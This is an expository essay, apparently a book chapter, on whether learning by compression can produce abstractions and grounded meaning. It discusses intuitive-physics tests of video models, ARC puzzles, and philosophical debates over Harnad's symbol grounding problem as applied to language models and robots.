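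Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, tested four versions of V-JEPA on PLATO's dataset. All four scored below 50 percent on inertia, where PLATO had scored 73. The comparison somewhat favors PLATO, which had trained on similar simulated scenes. Xu and Cai also checked whether the prediction error rose at the place and time of the impossible event. For one partly trained network, the result on 43 of 150 pairs depended on whether they used the error for the whole video or the error at the event. A network can therefore pass a test because of an error in an irrelevant part of the picture.

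### Learning from a child's point of view

Networks may need the kind of video that children see. SAYCam contains 472 hours of video from cameras worn on the heads of three children aged 6 to 32 months. Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake found that general-purpose networks trained on it learned to distinguish many categories of objects. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of one child's video and the speech the child heard. Given a word and four pictures, the network picked the right picture about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It learned by associating words with what was in view, so at least some word meanings can be learned without much built-in knowledge.

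Physics was harder. The V-JEPA model that Su and colleagues trained on SAYCam scored 50 percent on IntPhys 2, which is chance. Xu and Cai trained another version on BabyView, a newer collection of about 868 hours. As training went on, its error became more concentrated on the impossible events, but its accuracy improved only modestly.

These failures are weak evidence for innate knowledge. The children were recorded for only about two hours a week, and the networks couldn't control the camera or handle objects. Su and colleagues suspect that data on a child's own movements would help. Both collections also start at six months, by which age infants already pass some of the looking-time tests, so they leave out the experience from which infants might have learned to pass them.

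### Solving a puzzle by compressing it

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test learning with limited prior knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles presuppose only the kind of knowledge Spelke describes, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) explains that 200 of the 1,000 tasks were kept secret to test generalisation to tasks that neither the solver nor its developer has seen.

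Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, solved 20 percent of the evaluation puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI with a network of 76,000 parameters. The network starts from random values for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone to find a short description of the given grids. The same description then produces the missing grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a time of about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single graphics card.

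This is one of the clearest demonstrations that compression can replace a large amount of training data. But the network's design already includes several symmetries. It treats a puzzle as the same puzzle if we:

- reorder the examples
- exchange the colours
- rotate the grids by quarter turns
- reflect the grids.

For instance, a puzzle with three colours on a black background has 6 × 8 = 48 versions that differ only in colour and orientation, and the network doesn't have to learn separately how to handle each. Other parts of the network shift patterns by one cell or extend them along a line, including diagonally. Liao and Gu gave the network a lot of information about which differences don't matter, but not the concept of an object. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) also looks for the shortest description, but it describes grids in terms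 of objects from the start.

Large pretrained models have since surpassed this score. A preview of OpenAI's o3 reached 76 percent on the first version of ARC in December 2024. The organisers have since introduced two harder versions, and the latest consists of interactive games. By Chollet's standard, the large models' scores aren't directly comparable with Liao and Gu's, because those models had far more prior experience.

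### When the general rule comes first

Even if a learner needs abstract knowledge to learn quickly, it may be able to acquire that knowledge early. Suppose a robot gets a series of boxes of balls and tests two balls from each. In each of the first ten boxes, either both balls bounce or neither does. If each ball independently had a 1/2 chance of bouncing, the two would match in half of all boxes, so ten matches in a row would have a probability of 1 in 1,024. If every box contains only one kind of ball, the probability is 1. If the robot initially considered these two hypotheses equally likely, it is now over 99.9 percent sure of the general rule that balls in the same box behave alike. It still doesn't know whether the balls in the eleventh box bounce, but it needs to test only one of them to find out.

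*Learning a Theory of Causality*, by Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum, describes a learner that observed which events occurred together in several causal systems. It had to infer what caused what in each system at the same time as the general principles of causality that apply to all of them. It often found the correct general theory before it had worked out the causes in each system, because every system provided evidence about the theory. The paper calls this effect the "blessing of abstraction". The learner was almost as efficient as one that had the correct theory from the start.

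The simulated learner that Goodman and colleagues studied began with a logical language that could express the correct theory and its rivals, and with experience already divided into events and systems. Simple detectors that picked out useful clues in the input made learning faster. Goodman and colleagues therefore suggest building in a powerful learning mechanism and some perceptual aids instead of the concept of cause. This compromise is promising, but the simulation doesn't show that children learn this way.

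### Evolution as an earlier learner

A learner may benefit from a built-in abstraction without needing it. Berke and Jara-Ettinger note that people usually explain core knowledge by saying that it is hard to learn from experience or that it helps us learn other things. Neither explanation implies that it is impossible to learn. V-JEPA learned a version of object permanence without a built-in concept of objects, while PLATO suggests that building one in makes it easier to generalise from limited data. That may be reason enough for a chick to have the knowledge from birth, since it has to find its mother within days of hatching.

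If chicks have object permanence at birth, it is built into each chick, but their distant ancestors had no concept of an object. The abstraction emerged over many generations, as brains varied and natural selection preserved those that worked. Core knowledge is therefore good evidence about what individual animals start with, but it gives little reason to think that no learning process could produce the same abstractions.

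The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which is at most 6 billion bits, while a brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. The genome is too small to specify each connection separately, so any innate knowledge must be encoded compactly. This supports the idea that compression shapes even innate abstractions.

Machines can inherit abstractions much more directly than infants can. Sutton told Patel that one digital agent could learn about the world and pass what it learned to its copies, which would save a great deal of learning compared with children, who each have to start again. The first agent's abstractions would emerge from experience, but its copies would have them built in.

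Inherited knowledge can also be hard to correct. The chicks that grew up seeing only teleporting objects still expected objects to move continuously.

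## Does Harnad's symbol grounding argument rule out learning meaning by compression?

In 1990 Stevan Harnad argued that rearranging symbols can never give them a meaning of their own. Compression rearranges symbols too, so his argument may seem to rule it out as a source of meaning. A few bits in a compressed record may track a ball, and an engineer can say that they stand for its position, but a code isn't about balls merely because it is short. A chick that expects a hidden object to persist can also act on that expectation by walking behind a screen to find the object.

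### Symbols defined by other symbols

Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, defined a symbol system by eight properties:

1. It has physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as marks on paper or events in a computer.
2. It manipulates them according to explicit rules.
3. The rules themselves consist of tokens.
4. The rules respond only to the shapes of tokens, never to their meanings.
5. The manipulation consists of combining and recombining tokens.
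6. Some tokens are basic.
7. Others are strings made of basic ones.
8. Someone can systematically interpret the whole system, for example as describing objects.

A thermostat behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but it isn't a symbol system, because that rule isn't written down anywhere inside it.

Suppose you have to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of characters you look up leads only to more strings you don't know. This is very hard but possible if you already speak another language. Codebreakers have done similar things by using their first language, word frequencies and guesses about what people were likely to write about. Harnad thinks you couldn't learn Chinese this way as your first language, even with all of Chinese literature added to the dictionary.

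Harnad also used the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagines answering Chinese messages by following rules about the shapes of the characters. His answers could pass for a native speaker's, but he wouldn't understand a word. The answers have meaning only for the people who read them, and Harnad calls such meaning parasitic. The symbol grounding problem is how a system's symbols could have a meaning that doesn't depend on the people who read them.

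### From horses to zebras

Harnad's own solution has three layers:

| Representation | What it contains | What it makes possible | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iconic | a copy of the shape a horse casts on the retina | telling two horses apart | the senses |
| Categorical | only the features that distinguish horses from other things | calling a horse a horse | mostly learning, sometimes evolution |
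| Symbolic | names combined into descriptions | recognising a zebra from "horse with stripes" | combining names that are already grounded |

Someone who can recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra at first sight after hearing that description. The lower layers don't mean anything by themselves. An icon doesn't mean "horse" any more than a photograph does, and a category name is only a label until the system can combine it with other names into statements. Harnad's test for the whole system is whether it can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to.

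Harnad thought that some category detectors may be innate but most must be learned, since evolution couldn't anticipate every category we would need. Fodor had cited the apparent lack of features common to all horses as evidence that concepts like "horse" are innate. Harnad replied that nobody had looked for those features properly.

Categorical representations are abstractions, but Harnad admitted that he had no mechanism for finding the right features. He suggested using neural networks that receive icons together with their names. His argument doesn't exclude compression as another way to find them, though the features that save the most bits may not be the ones that distinguish horses from mules.

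### How many words need a direct connection to the world?

Most words can get their meaning from other words, as "zebra" does. To see how many can't, take a dictionary with five entries:

| Word | Words its definition uses |
|---|---|
| zebra | horse, stripe |
| horse | animal |
| animal | horse |
| stripe | line |
| line | stripe |

No definition uses "zebra", so you don't need it to learn the other four words. Those form two circles, each made of two words defined in terms of each other. You have to learn at least one word in each circle from outside the dictionary. If you learn "horse" and "stripe" by seeing horses and stripes, for example, you can look up the rest. Either word in each circle will do, so there are four pairs you could start with.

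In 2016 Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues applied this method to real dictionaries. They repeatedly removed the words that defined no other remaining words, which left about 10 percent of the dictionary. The smallest sets of words that could define all the others each contained about 1 percent of the dictionary, and each dictionary had a huge number of these sets. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog Skywritings, Harnad put the size of a minimal set at around 1,000 words. He added that people probably ground more words directly than the minimum and needn't all ground the same ones.

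This number is surprisingly small, but the calculation generously assumes that a reader understands a word once they know every word in its definition. Real definitions are approximate, and understanding them requires already knowing how to put words together. Harnad's scheme also needs logical words such as "not" and "all", which nobody learns by pointing at things.

### A learner with sensors and a learner with only text

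The dictionary argument concerns symbols that connect only to other symbols. Suppose a robot compresses its camera frames and motor commands, and one of its internal codes tracks a ball. The code may be as arbitrary in shape as a Chinese character, but it changes when the ball moves because light from the ball reaches the camera. The robot can also use the code to push the ball. The same would hold for AIXI if its observations came from a camera. Harnad's argument therefore doesn't rule out such a learner getting meaning from compression. The learner would still have to pass his test, and in 2023 he said that a language model that was also an autonomous robot "would have a shot at it" if its abilities were close to a human's.

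Sensory data may not be enough, though. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) imagine a model trained to predict the next clip in recordings of everything people see, hear, feel and do. It learns to link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feeling of a kick, but it has only connected one kind of recording to another. They concede that such recordings carry much more information about the world than text does.

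The argument is much stronger against a learner that compresses only text. If a planet were an exact mirror image of ours, down to the direction in which people write, its books would contain the same letters in the same order as ours, but "left" would refer to the opposite side. A learner couldn't work out from the books alone which side "left" means, however well it compressed them, whereas a robot could learn this by hearing the word during a single left turn.

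Text does contain a lot of information about how things relate to one another. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe experiments by Patel and Pavlick, who gave GPT-3 a few examples linking colour words to the numbers that computers use for colours. It then did well on colour words for which it had seen no example. It also learned to use direction words in small grid worlds, even when the researchers had rotated the worlds. Text seems to have supplied most of the structure, and a few examples linked it to something new, much as a few directly grounded words open up a dictionary. (The grids and colour numbers were still text, so GPT-3 never came into contact with a colour.)

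### A ban on borrowed meanings

The networks Harnad proposed learn from feedback that includes the names of things, so somebody has to know beforehand which icons are horses. The philosophers Taddeo and Floridi, in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, do not allow such help. Their "zero semantic commitment condition" requires that:

- the agent doesn't start with any meanings already installed
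- nobody who already has meanings supplies them from outside.

The agent may have sensors, motors, algorithms and even some education, provided that none of these already involves meaning.

In 2005, Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight earlier proposals that used sensing and acting to ground symbols, and concluded that all eight violated the condition. In Harnad's proposal, the feedback comes from a trainer who already knows the names. They objected that a network that learns without a trainer still depends on built-in biases and feature detectors. In a robot experiment by Aude Billard and Kerstin Dautenhahn, the learner picked up its words from a teacher robot that already had them. Taddeo and Floridi consider the ability to form representations the hardest part. An agent needs this ability to have even simple abstract categories, but a theory that takes it for granted assumes what it should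 explain.

Their own robot, FOTOC, consists of two coupled machines. The first moves around and senses light, and each kind of action or reading puts it into a particular internal state. The second attaches a symbol to that state, and the state is the symbol's initial meaning. All dark corners, for example, put the first machine into the same state, so they all get the same symbol. The robot's goals play no part in this, because a goal would bring in a standard of meaning from outside.

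But the robot enters the same state in every dark corner only because of how it is built. Taddeo and Floridi allow this because they count it as a similarity in hardware rather than in meaning. One could defend Harnad's innate category detectors, or a chick's built-in object permanence, in the same way. How strict the condition is therefore depends on how we distinguish hardware from meaning, and they don't distinguish them clearly enough to exclude Harnad's detectors while keeping their own sensors.

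The condition may also be too strict for any learner, including humans. Children learn most of their words from people who already know what they mean, and they may be born with some expectations about objects. If those expectations count as semantic, children violate both parts of the condition, yet we don't conclude that their words are meaningless. The condition is reasonable for a theory of how meaning first arose, which can't assume a teacher who already has it, but it is a poor test of whether a particular learner's symbols mean anything.

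### Is grounding the same thing as compression?

Liu (2025), in *An Algorithmic Information-Theoretic Perspective on the Symbol Grounding Problem*, defines grounding as compression. A "world" is a string of bits g, and a system S grounds it if

K(g | S) is much smaller than the length of g,

where K(g | S) is the length of the shortest program that prints g when it gets S as an additional input. Liu then argues that no fixed system can ground all worlds.

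Liu's definition fails on Harnad's example of a Chinese dictionary. Chinese text has many regularities, so an ordinary file-compression program can shrink the dictionary considerably. By Liu's definition that program has grounded the dictionary, although it can't connect any word to the thing it refers to. The shortest program also doesn't have to use S, so if a long dictionary is highly compressible, every system, even one that never runs, grounds it by this definition.

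The rest of the paper has five main steps, most of which use sound theorems:

1. *Most worlds are incompressible.* This is true, but a film made from a typical string would look like static, and a robot that finds no concepts in static hasn't missed any.
2. *For every system, there is a world it can't compress.* This is also true, but that world is again static from the system's point of view.
3. *A system can't work out how to compress a new world from its existing code.* It needs new information, which Liu says it can get by observation or learning. This is no obstacle to a learner, because observing is how a learner gets its data. And if the new world is random relative to the system, there are no regularities to learn, so the system can only store a copy.
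4. *A learning algorithm can't comprehend worlds beyond a certain complexity.* Liu derives this from a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, which shows that a consistent formal system can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above some limit. But finding a regularity means showing that a string's complexity is low, and any short program that prints the string does that. The theorem doesn't prevent a learner from finding one.
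5. *No algorithm can always find the shortest description.* This is true, but Liu's definition of grounding requires only a much shorter description, not the shortest.

These conclusions are about strings and programs, and they apply to meaning only if one accepts the definition, under which a file-compression program understands Chinese. The paper therefore gives no reason to think that a learner can or can't acquire meaning by compressing its experience.

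### Do language models mean what they write?

Most of the current dispute is about language models, and *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) treats their version of Harnad's problem as its contemporary form. In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller illustrated the problem with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the islanders' messages, and eventually cuts the cable and answers them itself. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult, since it had never seen a coconut. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. That counts against the prediction about behaviour, but the answers may still mean nothing to the octopus.

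In 1990 Harnad described grounding as a problem for theories of the mind, and said that engineers who only want intelligent performance have no reason to demand that their symbols have meaning. He suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robots, but never claimed that an ungrounded system would perform badly at everything. In a 2024 paper he asked why language models do so well without grounding, and suggested that text on such a scale may begin to resemble the world it describes.

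#### The argument from a model's history

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding. Words can connect to sensations, to other words, to a shared understanding between speakers, or to a store of facts. They think only the fifth, a connection between a representation and the thing it is about, is relevant here. It has two requirements:

1. The internal state carries information about the thing, possibly through a long chain of causes.
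2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information.

A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by pumping it. The second requirement gives internal states a function in a similar way, and it allows for errors because a state can fail to do what training selected it for.

For the first requirement, they compare a language model to a person who has never been near enriched uranium. The person's thoughts are still about uranium, because they come from people who have been near it. For the second, they point to the training that follows text prediction, in which developers reward factually accurate answers. Internal states that track the facts survive because they help the model give such answers.

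They argue more cautiously that text prediction alone can sometimes be enough, and their argument relies on compression. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. A model that tracks where the ball is can use that one variable to predict how thousands of differently worded stories continue, which takes fewer parameters than memorising them. Their main example is the network that learned to track an Othello board from lists of moves. They expect the argument to hold only in limited domains.

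The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), maintains that language models can meet both requirements without images or a body. Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (2026) agrees that only the connection to things matters, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

Suppose an untrained network happens by chance to have exactly the same parameters as a trained one. It would give the same answers, but on their account its states would mean nothing because they have no history. They accept this odd consequence. If they are right, whether a compressed model has meaning depends on how the learner arrived at it as well as on what it contains.

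#### Harnad's reply

Harnad accepts that we learn most words through other words. Blind people know a great deal about colour from what others tell them, but they understand the descriptions because they have grounded enough other words in their own experience. This weakens the comparison with uranium. Someone who has never seen uranium has lifted heavy things and touched metal, whereas a model trained only on text has no words grounded in its own experience to start from. In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière call the model's complete dependence on other people a substantial difference from the biological case.

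For Harnad, a word is directly grounded if its user can recognise and handle what it refers to. He also denies that neural networks escape the problem by computing with vectors, because the symbols of vector algebra are as arbitrary as any others. (In 1990 he had listed freedom from the grounding problem among the advantages of networks.)

The two sides disagree about the mirror planet. A text-only model trained on our books can't tell which side "left" refers to, so it fails Harnad's test. But people on our planet wrote the books, so by the causal standard the model's word "left" may still refer to our left. Further experiments on text prediction won't settle which standard is right. The second requirement can be partly tested, though. If raters reward answers that merely sound true, training may select states that track what raters believe instead of what is true.

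Robots may make the disagreement less important. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Google's Gemini Robotics and models from the company Physical Intelligence, which are trained on a combination of images, language and movements. Training preserves some of these models' internal states because they help a robot act successfully. This meets the causal standard and comes closer to Harnad's, though the models' concepts may still be partly alien to us.

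#### Images, norms and feelings

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), which Floridi co-wrote, argues that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because they exploit patterns in text written by people who have already connected words to the world. The paper extends this conclusion to models that use images or robot sensors, since they too receive only digital representations of the world. Wu and colleagues found that a matching scene made models give the right word a higher probability than co-occurrence alone could explain. When they disabled some of the parts of the network that carry information about the scene, the models' predictions got worse. Floridi and his co-authors call this a more complex way of getting around the problem.

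That is a strong argument about text, but applied to robots it would also rule out meaning in brains, which receive only signals from the eyes and hands, not the objects themselves. The paper's answer is that humans have experiences while robots only process representations. If that is the difference, the objection is about consciousness, and neither better sensors nor better compression would address it.

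The philosopher Reto Gubelmann denied in 2024 that Harnad's problem applies to language models. He traced it to the theory that the mind works by manipulating inner symbols, which then need something to connect them to the world. If the meaning of a word lies in how people use it according to shared norms, no such connection is needed, and training can teach a model to follow those norms. Floridi and his co-authors reply that following a norm isn't the same as taking part in it. When Alice states that Paris is the capital of France, others can ask her for reasons and hold her responsible if she is wrong. Nobody can hold a model responsible in this way. This reply is plausible for promises and assertions, but it is less clear why a robot must be responsible for anything for its code for "ball" to be about balls.

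Bennett (2023), in *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors*, argues that meaning depends on goals. In his theory, a symbol connects a sign to its effect on an organism. The organism's goals, which come from feelings such as hunger or pain, determine that effect. He concludes that the language models of the time neither understood meaning as humans do nor intended what people read into their answers, and he proposes simulating human feelings. Reward functions could play the role of feelings if one sets aside conscious experience. On this view, compression could give a robot the concept "ball", but the concept would mean nothing to the robot unless it had a reason to care about balls.

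### Names that a group works out together

A robot that grounds its own symbols may still be unable to talk to another robot, which may use different symbols or divide the world into different categories. The roboticist Tadahiro Taniguchi argues that symbols emerge from a community, whose members form categories through their own bodies while they negotiate shared names. In Taddeo and Floridi's account, by contrast, each agent grounds its first symbols alone and communicates afterwards.

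Taniguchi and his colleagues study this with a naming game. Two robots look at the same object, each through its own sensors, and the first proposes a name. The second compares how well the proposed name and its current name fit what it perceives, and accepts the proposal with probability

min(1, P(perception | proposed name) / P(perception | current name)).

Suppose a robot's perception has a probability of 0.6 under the name it currently uses, "wug", and 0.15 under the proposed name, "dax". The robot then switches to "dax" a quarter of the time. If the probabilities were reversed, it would always switch. The robots take turns and adjust their categories as they go.

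Under the model's assumptions, this game carries out a standard statistical procedure for inferring a latent variable, the shared name, from both robots' perceptions, although neither robot can access the other's sensors. In 2024 Taniguchi proposed that human language works the same way on a much larger scale, and so encodes what a whole society has experienced. This would explain why a language model can learn so much about a world it has never sensed. It is also a form of compression in which the community is the learner and each member is directly connected to the world.

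The naming game shows that nobody has to supply the names or the categories in advance. But the game is built so that both robots attend to the same object and know when to speak. Human infants have to achieve this with the help of pointing, gaze and patient adults.
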